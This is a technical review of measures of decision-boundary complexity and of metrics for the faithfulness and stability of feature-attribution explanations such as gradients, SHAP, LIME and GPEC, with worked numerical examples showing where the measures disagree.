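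Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, traced the difficulty of a classification problem to three sources:

- Class ambiguity means that the features can't distinguish the classes for some inputs. In many fonts the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, so no classifier can separate them by shape alone.
- Boundary complexity means that even the simplest boundary with the lowest possible error takes a long description. The extreme case is a set of points with random but fixed labels, where the only description may be a list of every point and its label.
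- Sample sparsity means that there are too few examples to determine where the boundary runs between them, which is worst when there are many features.

The length of the shortest possible description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Ho therefore used geometric measures as stand-ins, and called what they measure on a fixed sample "apparent complexity". A sparse sample can make a complicated problem look simple, because it may miss isolated regions of one class entirely, and it can also make a simple problem look complicated.

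Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *How Complex is your classification problem?*, surveyed measures of this kind. Three of them bear most directly on the boundary:

- The linear-classifier error, L2, is the share of examples that a linear support vector machine (a standard method for fitting a flat boundary) puts in the wrong class.
- The nearest-neighbour error, N3, is the share of examples whose nearest other example belongs to a different class.
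- The share of borderline points, N1, uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. N1 is the share of examples with at least one link to an example of another class.

All three take little compute. With $n$ examples and $m$ features, N1 and N3 need on the order of $mn^2$ operations, or about two billion for 10,000 examples with 20 features.

A small dataset shows how these measures work and how they can give conflicting results. It has four examples of class A at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(6,0)$, and four of class B directly above them at height 1.

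1. The line $x_2=0.5$ separates the classes, so L2 is 0.
2. Each example's nearest neighbour is the one directly above or below it, at distance 1, because the nearest example of its own class is 2 away. Every nearest neighbour has the wrong class, so N3 is 1.
3. The spanning tree starts with the four vertical links of length 1 and joins the resulting pairs with three horizontal links of length 2. Every example has a vertical link, so N1 is also 1.

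The same dataset therefore has the lowest possible score on one measure and the highest possible score on the other two. The next table shows the scores with more examples from the same two rows, and with a different choice of distance.

| Dataset | L2 | N3 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples, 2 apart in each row | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 examples, 0.5 apart in each row | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The original 8, with each feature divided by its range | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

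The true boundary is the same straight line in all three rows. In the first row, N1 and N3 are high because the gap between the classes is narrower than the gaps between neighboring points in the same class, a case Ho warns about. Dividing each feature by its range, as Lorena and colleagues do, stretches the short vertical axis and removes most of the effect. Published values of N1 and N3 are comparable only if the distances and sample densities are too.

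L2 has the opposite weakness, because it can't rank datasets that a flat boundary separates. Ho tested 844 two-class problems built from 14 public datasets and found that 452 were linearly separable, so L2 is 0 for more than half. Some of these problems had very few examples and many features, and a flat boundary can nearly always separate such data. L2 also barely measures how much a boundary bends. In the wavy example, the best straight line misclassifies 1.9% of inputs for $k=1$ and 3.2% for $k=20$. The second boundary has twenty times as many waves, but the error rises little because the waves are no higher.

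Noisy labels affect all three measures. In the earlier example with a straight boundary and 30% of labels flipped at random, two close neighbours on the same side have different labels with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$. With plenty of data, N3 is therefore about 0.42 and L2 about 0.30, and these values reflect class ambiguity.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose another data-only measure, based on the number of bits needed to encode the data to a given precision. Encoding each class separately takes fewer bits than encoding everything together, unless the classes have the same mean and the same spread in every direction. Unlike older measures that compare class averages, this one can distinguish two concentric rings. But in a fine checkerboard, both classes have nearly the same mean and spread, so the saving almost disappears even though the classes never overlap.

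None of these numbers depends on the model under study. L2 and N3 do use classifiers, but they use the same ones whatever model is being studied. In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guan and Loew (2020) trained two neural networks on the same 400 examples, which formed two well-separated clusters. One network had 5 parameters and learned a straight boundary, while the other had 927 and learned a bent one. Both classified every training example correctly. L2, N1 and N3 are the same for both networks, because they depend only on the training examples.

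### Measures of the trained model

#### An entropy score for points on the boundary

Guan and Loew's own measure starts from the trained model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an example from each class and draw the straight line between them. The model's class must change somewhere along it.
2. Find a point where it changes by repeatedly halving the interval. Eight halvings locate the point to within 1/256 of the line's length.
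3. Repeat for many pairs, which gives a cloud of points on the boundary.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions in which the cloud varies most, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, divided by its maximum:

$$\mathrm{DBC} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log p_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction.

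With two features, a straight boundary correctly scores 0. A circle scores 1, but so does a circle with a lumpy edge, so the score for the whole boundary can't distinguish a smooth round boundary from a ragged one. It also barely separates the wavy boundaries. If the boundary points are spread evenly along $x_1$, the score is 0.007 for $k=1$ and 0.016 for $k=20$. Both scores are close to 0 because the boundary is about six units wide and its waves are only 0.1 high.

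Guan and Loew address this by scoring small sections of the boundary. They pair one example with another from the opposite class and with that second example's nearest neighbours, so that the boundary points come from a single neighbourhood, and repeat this across the dataset. For a 0.314-wide section of the wavy boundary centred on $x_1=0$, the local score is 0.00 for $k=1$ and 0.48 for $k=20$. Guan and Loew acknowledge that a complicated boundary can still get a low score if too few boundary points are sampled. For example, if the only boundary points for $k=20$ were at $x_1=0$, 0.314, 0.628 and so on, they would all have height 0 and the score would be 0.

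A more basic problem is that even a flat boundary can get a high score when there are many features. In three dimensions, a flat boundary is a plane, and points that vary equally in both of its directions score $\log 2/\log 3=0.63$. With 30 features, a flat boundary can score up to 0.99. The score therefore depends on how the data spread along the boundary as well as on how the boundary bends. This is a good reason to follow Guan and Loew's advice to compare scores only between models trained on the same dataset.

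Guan and Loew tested the score on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. A network with 1,481 parameters had a mean local score of 0.087 and a test accuracy of 97.0%, while a network with 32,001 parameters had a score of 0.113 and an accuracy of 92.1%. Among three networks trained on photographs of cats and dogs, those with lower scores were again more accurate. Guan and Loew treat test accuracy as the ground truth because they hypothesise that simpler boundaries generalise better. These results therefore support the score as a predictor of accuracy, but they can't independently show that it measures complexity. Only the two-dimensional experiment shows that, because the boundary is visible in two dimensions.

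#### Counting the flat pieces

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so a natural measure of its complexity is the number of pieces. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) developed a method for counting them exactly in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the score $f(x)=|x|-1$. The predicted class changes at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, so the boundary has two pieces.

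1. Write the score as the difference between two functions, each of which is the largest of several linear functions. In this case $f(x)=\max(x,-x)-1$.
2. Turn each linear function $ax+b$ into the point $(a,b)$. The first part gives $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the second gives $(0,1)$.
3. Stretch a string over the top of all these points. It runs from $(-1,0)$ up to $(0,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$.
4. Count the edges that join a point from one part to a point from the other. Both edges do, so the boundary has two pieces.

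With more features, the string becomes a surface and the pieces become segments, flat patches or higher-dimensional equivalents. The number of points grows quickly as the network gets deeper, and Piwek and colleagues describe the method as impractical for large models. Their experiments used two features and two hidden layers. The following table shows their averages over ten runs on a dataset of two interleaved spirals. Adversarial training means training on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

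| Training method | Boundary pieces | Linear pieces of the score | Sum of squared weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 283 | 93.60% |
| With random noise added to inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 322 | 99.15% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 356 | 99.35% |

The sum of squared weights rose as the number of boundary pieces fell. Ranking the three boundaries by this sum would therefore have put them in the wrong order, even though small weights are a common sign of a simple network.

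The count ignores how long the pieces are and how sharply they meet, which Piwek and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, a network that approximates the boundary with one wave of 100 short segments has the same count as a network that uses twenty waves of five segments each. A smooth bend can also have a higher count than a jagged one if the network builds it from many nearly parallel pieces.

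#### How much data it takes to pin the boundary down

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, measure something other than shape. They ask how closely a network trained on part of the data reproduces the boundary of a network trained on all of it. Let $S$ be the training set and $S_\eta$ a subset that contains a share $\eta$ of it. The reconstruction error is

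$$\epsilon = \inf_{S_\eta\subset S}\ \Pr\bigl[\text{a network trained on } S \text{ and one trained on } S_\eta \text{ disagree on } x\bigr],$$

where the probability covers new inputs and the randomness of training. A boundary is simple in this sense if a small $\eta$ gives a small $\epsilon$, because a few examples are then enough to fix it. With $\eta=1$, the measure shows how much the boundary changes when the same data go through training again with a different random seed.

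This measure takes much more computation than the others. Searching all the subsets is infeasible, so Lei and colleagues chose subsets by ranking the examples by importance, and they still trained 1,000 networks to plot $\epsilon$ against $\eta$ for two image datasets. The result also describes a whole training procedure, so we can't use it to tell whether one particular network from that procedure has an unusually complicated boundary.

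The measure counts only the inputs on which two networks disagree, so it can be misleading about the shape of their boundaries. If one run learns the boundary with twenty waves and another learns the same waves shifted by half a wavelength, the two networks disagree on 6.4% of inputs. Two networks with straight, gently tilted boundaries can disagree on just as many. If the data are dense enough for every run to learn the same twenty waves, the disagreement is close to zero.

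Disagreement also overlaps with inaccuracy. If a share $p$ of the runs gives the wrong one of two classes at every input, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so disagreement on 32% of inputs means an error of at least 20%. Lei and colleagues prove that this lower limit holds even when $p$ varies between inputs, provided the average error is at most one half. A study that used disagreement to account for poor explanations would need to rule out poor accuracy as the cause.

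#### Does curvature mislead without the data?

Lei and colleagues object to measuring complexity by curvature alone. They argue that a strongly curved boundary results from a hard classification task, so analyzing the geometry without the data can be misleading. They add that geometric properties are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The point about causes matters for predicting accuracy, which is their subject, but it matters less for explanations, because a gradient near the boundary depends on how the boundary bends there, whatever the cause. The objection does apply to curvature in places with no data. Suppose a boundary is flat wherever real inputs lie and has twenty waves beyond them. Its maximum curvature is 40, but gradient explanations of real inputs are all computed far from the waves. Sampling the boundary between pairs of real examples, as Guan and Loew do, reduces this problem.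 LIME and SHAP query the model at artificial inputs, so bends outside the data can still affect their explanations.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Piwek and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of boundary pieces. Lei and colleagues concluded that it makes boundaries more complex, because each training example then influences the boundary through a ball of altered copies, and they found that it increased disagreement between runs. The datasets also differed, and adversarial training raised accuracy on Piwek and colleagues' spirals but lowered it on Lei and colleagues' images. The two findings are compatible, but neither supports a general claim that adversarial training makes boundaries simpler or more complicated.

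### A measure around one prediction

All the model measures above can average over regions irrelevant to the input being explained. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) introduces GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation unCertainty), which concentrates on the boundary near that input. It assumes that one explanation is a poor guide to another if the stretch of boundary between them is long and winding.

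1. Sample the boundary. The algorithm searches between inputs of different classes for points where the class changes.
2. Estimate distances along the boundary. It links neighbouring samples and takes the shortest path through the links as the distance $d(m_i,m_j)$ between samples $m_i$ and $m_j$.
3. Form the kernel. It converts each distance into a similarity, $e^{-\lambda d(m_i,m_j)}$, which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0.
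4. Weight by closeness. For an input $x$, each boundary sample $m_i$ gets a weight $w_i(x)$ proportional to $e^{-\rho\|x-m_i\|^2}$, and the weights add up to 1. The similarity of two inputs is then

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{i,j} w_i(x)\,w_j(x')\,e^{-\lambda d(m_i,m_j)}.$$

5. Read off the uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known ones, using a kernel to decide how much each known value counts. GPEC takes a set of reference inputs $X$ with known explanations and computes the variance of its prediction for a new input:

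$$V(x)=k(x,x)-k(X,x)^{\top}\bigl[K+\sigma^2 I\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x).$$

$K$ contains the similarities between the reference inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the estimator noise, the variance between repeated runs of the explanation method on the same input. For a method with no randomness, $\sigma^2$ is 0.

#### The distance in the wavy example

The length of the wavy boundary between $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ is

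$$\int_0^1\sqrt{1+A^2k^2\cos^2(kx_1)}\;dx_1,$$

which is 1.00 for $k=1$ and 1.69 for $k=20$. The straight-line distance between the end points is 1.00 in both cases. With $\lambda=1$, the similarity of the end points is therefore 0.37 for $k=1$ and 0.18 for $k=20$.

The uncertainty is easiest to compute when both inputs lie on the boundary. Hill and colleagues prove that, as $\rho$ increases, the weight for each such input concentrates entirely on the input itself, so step 4 can be skipped. With one reference input and no noise, the variance is $1-e^{-2\lambda d}$. The table applies this formula to the two boundary points compared earlier, with the reference input at $x_1=0$ and the new input at $x_1=0.157$.

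| | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the boundary | 0.158 | 0.264 |
| Similarity | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Variance | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Change in the gradient's direction | less than 0.1 degrees | 127 degrees |

GPEC ranks the two boundaries correctly, but its values differ much less than the gradients do. For $k=1$ the two gradients have almost the same direction, so the known explanation predicts the new one very well. The variance is still 0.27, because distance reduces the similarity even along a flat boundary. Part of a GPEC value therefore reflects only how far away the reference inputs are, so the value isn't the expected error of an explanation.

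#### Where the method can go wrong

By Hill and colleagues' theorem, bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the similarity between inputs. The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but the theorem fits the method's purpose and the wavy example. The proof covers only small values of $\rho$, for which the weights barely favour nearby parts of the boundary. For large $\rho$, bending the boundary can raise the similarity instead. For example, if the boundary is flat along $x_2=0$, the inputs $(-0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$ have nearest boundary points that are 1 apart, so with $\lambda=1$ their similarity approaches 0.37 as $\rho$ grows. Adding a thin spike that ends just below $(0,1)$ makes its tip the nearest boundary point to both inputs, and their similarity rises towards 1.

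An input's similarity to itself, $k(x,x)$, is less than 1 when the weights cover several boundary points, and it falls as the boundary between those points gets longer. Far from any reference input, the variance is close to $k(x,x)$, so a more complicated boundary could produce lower uncertainty. Hill and colleagues offer a normalised kernel that removes this problem by fixing every self-similarity at 1, but their theorem is about the unnormalised kernel.

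Whether GPEC is local depends on $\rho$ and on the units of the features. Hill and colleagues use $\rho=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ by default, which gives a boundary point one unit from the input 90% of the weight it would have at distance zero. In the wavy example with $k=20$, one unit is more than three wavelengths, so GPEC would average over much of the boundary unless the user increased $\rho$.

The estimated distances also depend on how the algorithm links the samples. Suppose $k=20$ and each wave has four samples, at the crest, the trough and the two crossings of the centre line. If the algorithm links each sample only to the next one along the curve, the estimated length per unit of $x_1$ is 1.62, close to the true average of 1.68. If it links each sample to its four nearest neighbours, the crossings link directly to one another, and the shortest path runs straight through the waves with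 a length of 1.00 per unit. When a boundary has separate parts, such as the two parallel lines $x_1=-1$ and $x_1=1$, no path connects them, so the method treats points on opposite lines as completely dissimilar even though both lines are flat.

The algorithm does most of its computation before producing any explanations, because it samples the boundary and estimates the distances once and can then reuse them. Hill and colleagues report that 100 uncertainty estimates for a census dataset took 0.11 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its own uncertainty by repeatedly querying the model.

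#### What the experiments test

Hill and colleagues first tested GPEC on an artificial boundary, $x_2=2\cos(10/x_1)$, which oscillates faster as $x_1$ approaches 0. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest for $x_1$ between −4 and 4, where the boundary oscillates most. Other uncertainty estimates did not show this pattern.

Hill and colleagues' regularisation test compares whole models. They had no direct way to measure boundary complexity, so they varied regularisation, a training penalty that favours simpler models. For the tabular datasets, they trained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with an increasing penalty on the number of leaves. For images, they trained neural networks with an increasing penalty on the size of the weights. The table shows the average uncertainty with no penalty and with the strongest penalty. Naive-GP is the same kind of Gaussian process without information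 about the boundary, and BayesLIME is the LIME counterpart of BayesSHAP.

| Estimate | German Credit | Census | Online Shoppers | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPEC | 2.665 → 0.250 | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.029 → 0.028 |
| Naive-GP | 0.330 → 2.533 | 0.498 → 0.467 | 3.699 → 3.730 | 4.00 → 3.99 | 0.902 → 0.902 |
| BayesSHAP | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.031 → 0.031 | 0.025 → 0.008 | not run |
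| BayesLIME | 0.085 → 0.045 | 0.097 → 0.095 | 0.098 → 0.093 | 2.452 → 0.737 | not run |

GPEC fell by 91% on German Credit and 26% on Census. The other methods mostly changed little on the tabular data, though BayesLIME nearly halved on German Credit, and CXPlain, which trains a second model to produce explanations, ended slightly higher on all three tabular datasets. But on MNIST, BayesSHAP and BayesLIME fell by about as much as GPEC, even though neither uses the boundary. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising the networks also made the explanations more stable. On CIFAR-10, GPEC hardly changed. Either the penalty barely changed the boundary or GPEC failed to detect the change, and we can't tell which without an independent measure of the boundary.

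The test is reasonable evidence that GPEC responds to model complexity, at least on the tabular data and the simpler images. It isn't evidence that the explanations improved, because Hill and colleagues did not compare the uncertainty with the error of any explanation. GPEC's variance formula contains the kernel and the estimator noise, but not the explanations themselves. With $\lambda$ and $\rho$ fixed and a method that has no randomness, GPEC would therefore give the same uncertainty for a gradient, exact SHAP values or a list of zeros. Showing that high uncertainty warns of a bad explanation would require scoring the explanations separately and checking whether the worst ones occur where the uncertainty is high.

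### Which measure suits which question

The table matches each measure to the question it is best suited to. It leaves out the size of a surrogate tree because the tree is itself an explanation, so its size isn't an independent measure of the boundary. An experiment that varies both the data and the model needs at least one measure of each.

| Question | Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
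|---|---|---|---|
| Could a flat boundary separate the classes? | Linear-classifier error (L2) | Labelled data | Is 0 for every separable dataset, including very sparse ones |
| How closely do the classes mix? | Nearest-neighbour error (N3) or share of borderline points (N1) | Labelled data | Responds to noisy labels, sparse samples and the scale of the features |
| Which of two models trained on the same data has the more irregular boundary? | Guan and Loew's local score | Labelled data and queries to the models | Misses bends between samples, and can be high for a flat boundary with many features |
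| How many flat pieces does the boundary of a small ReLU network have? | Piwek and colleagues' count | The network's weights | Ignores the length of the pieces and the angles between them |
| How much data does it take to fix the boundary? | Lei and colleagues' variability | Many rounds of training | Measures disagreement between models, which can be low for a winding boundary |
| Does the boundary wind near this input? | Hill and colleagues' GPEC | Boundary samples, reference inputs and chosen values of λ and ρ | Also rises with distance from the reference inputs |

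## How to measure the quality of an explanation

A separate score for explanations can measure faithfulness, stability or usefulness to a person. Hill and colleagues' test of GPEC had no such score. Researchers have proposed several formulas for faithfulness and stability, and these formulas can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### One example scored several ways

Take the score

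$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 5x_1 + x_2 + 6x_2x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$, where it equals 12, and let the model choose the positive class when the score is at least 6. The product bends the boundary, because the effect of feature 2 depends on the value of feature 3. To remove a feature, we set it to a baseline value of 0. Removing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers the score by 5, 7 or 6. Removing features 1 and 2 lowers it by 12, features 1 and 3 by 11, and features 2 and 3 by 7.

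The gradient at this input is $(5,7,6)$. SHAP, with absent features set to 0, gives $(5,4,3)$ because it splits the product's contribution of 6 equally between features 2 and 3. Both explanations are correct by their own definitions and contain no estimator noise. Each feature is one unit from its baseline, so the gradient and SHAP values are on the same scale.

#### Faithfulness

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove sets of features and check whether the fall in the score follows the sum of their attributions. If $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ removed, faithfulness is the correlation

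$$\operatorname{Corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

over sets of a fixed size $n$. With $n=1$, the gradient matches the falls of 5, 7 and 6 exactly and scores 1, while SHAP scores −0.5. With $n=2$, the gradient's sums are 12, 11 and 13 and SHAP's are 9, 8 and 7. The actual falls are 12, 11 and 7, so SHAP now scores 0.94 and the gradient −0.76. The Faithfulness Estimate that Pereira and colleagues used is a similar measure, also on a scale from −1 to 1.

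Correlation ignores the size of the attributions, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does depend on size. It treats the attributions as a forecast of how the score will change and takes the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

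The perturbation $I$ is random, and the user chooses its distribution. If $I$ removes one feature at random, the gradient's infidelity is 0 and SHAP's is 6, because SHAP is wrong by 3 for each of features 2 and 3. If $I$ removes a random pair of features, the gradient's infidelity is 12 and SHAP's is still 6.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the set $R$ of the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest. If $x_R$ is the input with only those features kept,

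$$\mathrm{COMP}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}=f(x)-f(x_R).$$

High comprehensiveness means the model needed the chosen features, and low sufficiency means they are nearly enough on their own. Both measures come from work on text, but *CID* (2025) applies them to tabular data. The measures normally use the probability of the predicted class. Dividing the example's score by 12 would put it on that scale without changing any ranking. For $k=1$, the gradient picks feature 2 and SHAP picks feature 1. Removing feature 2 lowers the score more, but feature 1 alone gives a higher score than feature 2 alone.

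Deletion and insertion repeat these tests for every $k$. Deletion removes features from most to least important and averages the model's scores, so a lower average is better. The gradient's order gives scores of 12, 5, 5 and 0, and SHAP's gives 12, 7, 0 and 0. Insertion starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them in the same order, so a higher average is better.

#### Stability

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among inputs within a radius $r$, and average sensitivity is the mean change:

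$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|z-x\|\le r}\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|.$$

In the example, six neighbours differ from the input by 0.1 in one feature. The gradient doesn't change when feature 1 moves, but it changes by 0.6 when feature 2 or feature 3 does. The SHAP values change by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.42 when features 1, 2 and 3 move, respectively. Across these neighbours, the gradient is therefore more stable than SHAP on average but less stable in the worst case. However, checking only a few neighbours can miss the largest change. Across all points within 0.1, SHAP is less stable than the gradient in the worst case, because its largest change, 0.68, occurs when features 2 and 3 increase together.

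Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours that appear in the dataset and receive the same prediction. Few inputs may qualify near a boundary or in sparse data, and the maximum change in the explanation tends to be smaller when it is taken over fewer neighbours. This version can therefore make explanations near a winding boundary look more stable than they are.

#### Fit, agreement and known answers

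Attributions also define a linear surrogate, $g(z)=f(x)+\phi^{\top}(z-x)$. Its fit is the share of the score's variation that it reproduces over a set of test points:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z (f(z)-g(z))^2}{\sum_z (f(z)-\bar f)^2}.$$

If the test points are the eight combinations of moving each feature up or down by 0.1, the gradient reproduces 99.7% and SHAP 83%. With moves of 1, the gradient reproduces 75% and SHAP 63%.

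Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, add a test of the boundary itself, which they call prescriptivity. It finds the nearest point at which the surrogate predicts a change of class and measures how far the model's score there is from the threshold. In the example, where the threshold is 6, the gradient's surrogate leads to a point with a score of 6.75, so the class hasn't changed. SHAP's leads to a score of 4.52, which is further from the threshold but does change the class. Amparore and colleagues count both as errors. For one person in a dataset on drug use, they found that LIME matched the model better in the neighbourhood (0.76 against 0.38) but SHAP had better prescriptivity.

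When no reference answer is available, researchers often compare methods with each other. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that different methods may give different attributions, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In the example, the two explanations have one of their top two features in common, and their rank correlation is −0.5. Neither explanation contains an error, so disagreement between methods is weak evidence that either one is wrong.

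An experimenter can compare explanations of a synthetic function with a known answer, but has to decide what counts as that answer. If it is the vector of slopes, SHAP is wrong by 4.24, and if it is the Shapley values, the gradient is wrong by the same amount. It is fairer to compare each method's estimate with the exact value of what that method is meant to estimate. A feature that the function doesn't use also gives a fair test, because its value is zero under both definitions.

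| Measure | Better | Gradient (5, 7, 6) | SHAP (5, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature removed | higher | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two removed | higher | −0.76 | 0.94 |
| Infidelity, one removed | lower | 0 | 6 |
| Infidelity, two removed | lower | 12 | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | higher | 7 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | higher | 7 | 12 |
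| Sufficiency, top feature | lower | 11 | 7 |
| Sufficiency, top two | lower | 5 | 6 |
| Deletion | lower | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Insertion | higher | 5 | 5.75 |
| Average sensitivity, six neighbours | lower | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Maximum sensitivity, six neighbours | lower | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Maximum sensitivity, all points within 0.1 | lower | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Surrogate fit, moves of 0.1 | higher | 0.997 | 0.83 |
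| Distance from the threshold at the predicted boundary | lower | 0.75 | 1.48 |

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same explanations in a different order. Their proof uses one model with four on-off features, one input and three explanations, with $k=2$:

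| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The model isn't exotic, since switching on a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices the evaluator makes: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs to test that claim on, and how to combine the results. For example, a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice to produce it. They therefore argue that the intended use of the explanation should determine the criterion, and they reject the idea that one criterion is correct and the others are poor measures of it. Their example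 is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, giving the principal reasons for the decision.

That argument is persuasive for a lender with a defined duty, but it is less useful for a general study of decision boundaries, where no single use determines the criteria. Such a study should choose its criteria before looking at the results and report each one separately, because an average would hide conflicts between them.

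The choice also matters more when the boundary is curved. Without the product term, the example's score would be $5x_1+x_2$ and the boundary would be flat. The gradient and SHAP would then both be $(5,1,0)$, so every faithfulness measure in the table would give them the same result.

### How a measure can create a link with the boundary

If a study finds that explanations score worse for models with more complicated boundaries, the drop could have at least four causes other than worse explanations.

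#### Sensitivity follows the model's curvature

Maximum sensitivity counts every change in an explanation, including changes that correctly reflect the model. At $(0,0.5)$ in the wavy example, the exact gradient changes by at most 0.0005 within a radius of 0.1 when $k=1$, and by up to 2.83 when $k=20$. The curvature bound limits the sensitivity of an exact gradient to the curvature times the radius, so a study that correlates sensitivity with curvature is largely comparing two measures of curvature.

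On a synthetic function, an experimenter can check an explanation by reporting its error against the known answer alongside its sensitivity. On a trained network with a smooth score, the experimenter can measure infidelity with perturbations much smaller than the suspected bends. If infidelity stays near zero while sensitivity rises, the model's behaviour is changing and the explanation is following it correctly.

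Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity, even though it gives the reader no information about the model. Any study that treats low sensitivity as a sign of quality should include a constant explanation as a control and confirm that its other measures score it poorly.

Infidelity has a related problem when the perturbations are large. With bell-curve perturbations of width 0.1, infidelity equals the square of the root-mean-square error given earlier for the wavy example. Even LIME, the best linear fit, therefore has some infidelity for $k=20$ but practically none for $k=1$. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity. This minimum is the error caused by the linear format, so an experimenter can subtract it from each method's infidelity to find the error caused by the method itself.

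LIME also has a much lower maximum sensitivity than the gradient for $k=20$ (0.38 against 2.83). Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing an explanation in this way can improve both sensitivity and infidelity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the conflict is between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity aren't strictly opposed. A wavier boundary widens the gap between these two kinds of fidelity, so the size of the perturbations can determine which method appears to handle complexity.

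#### Estimator noise grows with the number of features

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a regression to a sample, and a regression with more coefficients needs a larger sample. Take a simple version of LIME that draws $n$ samples from a bell curve of width $s$, weights them equally and applies no penalty. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the part of the score that a linear function can't reproduce. If that part acts like random error, the squared errors of the $d$ coefficients add up to roughly

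$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d}.$$

With $n=200$, going from 10 features to 100 multiplies this total by about 19. The next table shows the formula applied to the wavy example after adding features that the model ignores, which doesn't change the waves.

| Features | Samples | Typical error, k = 1 | Typical error, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0004 | 0.65 |
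| 100 | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |

For $k=20$ the coefficient of $x_1$ is only −0.27, which is too small to distinguish from the noise with 100 features and 200 samples. The table also shows that the noise requires both a nonlinear score and many features relative to the number of samples. A nearly linear score produces almost no noise, even with many features, so a nonlinear score does make explanations noisier at a fixed sample budget. In the last row, however, using ten times the samples removes the effect of having ten times the features. Comparing datasets with different numbers of features at one budget therefore can't separate the two causes.

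Running an explanation method repeatedly on the same input directly tests whether its explanations are repeatable. Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP 50 times on each input and measured how much the sets of top features overlapped. Kernel SHAP was perfectly repeatable on a dataset with 10 features and unstable on datasets with 15, 30 and 279. The default limit on how many subsets of features it evaluates explains this difference. For $d$ features, the limit is $2d+2^{11}$ subsets, while an exact calculation needs $2^d$. An exact calculation for 10 features needs 1,024 subsets, which is within the limit of 2,068, but 15 features need 32,768 and the limit is 2,078.

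Amparore and colleagues also varied the size of a neural network on the dataset with 15 features. Explanations seemed to become less repeatable as the networks became more non-linear, but the relation was irregular, and some simple networks had unstable explanations too. Because the number of features was constant, this is better evidence for an effect of the model than a comparison between datasets would be, but they didn't measure the decision boundary.

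Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on each input to find how far down its feature ranking a reader can trust. They estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution across the runs and measure how much the distributions overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are separated by at least a chosen amount. On synthetic data, $k$ fell as they added features while keeping the true importances between 0 and 0.4. Adding features within the same range narrows the gaps between their importances, so rankings become less certain even if the shape of the boundary doesn't change.

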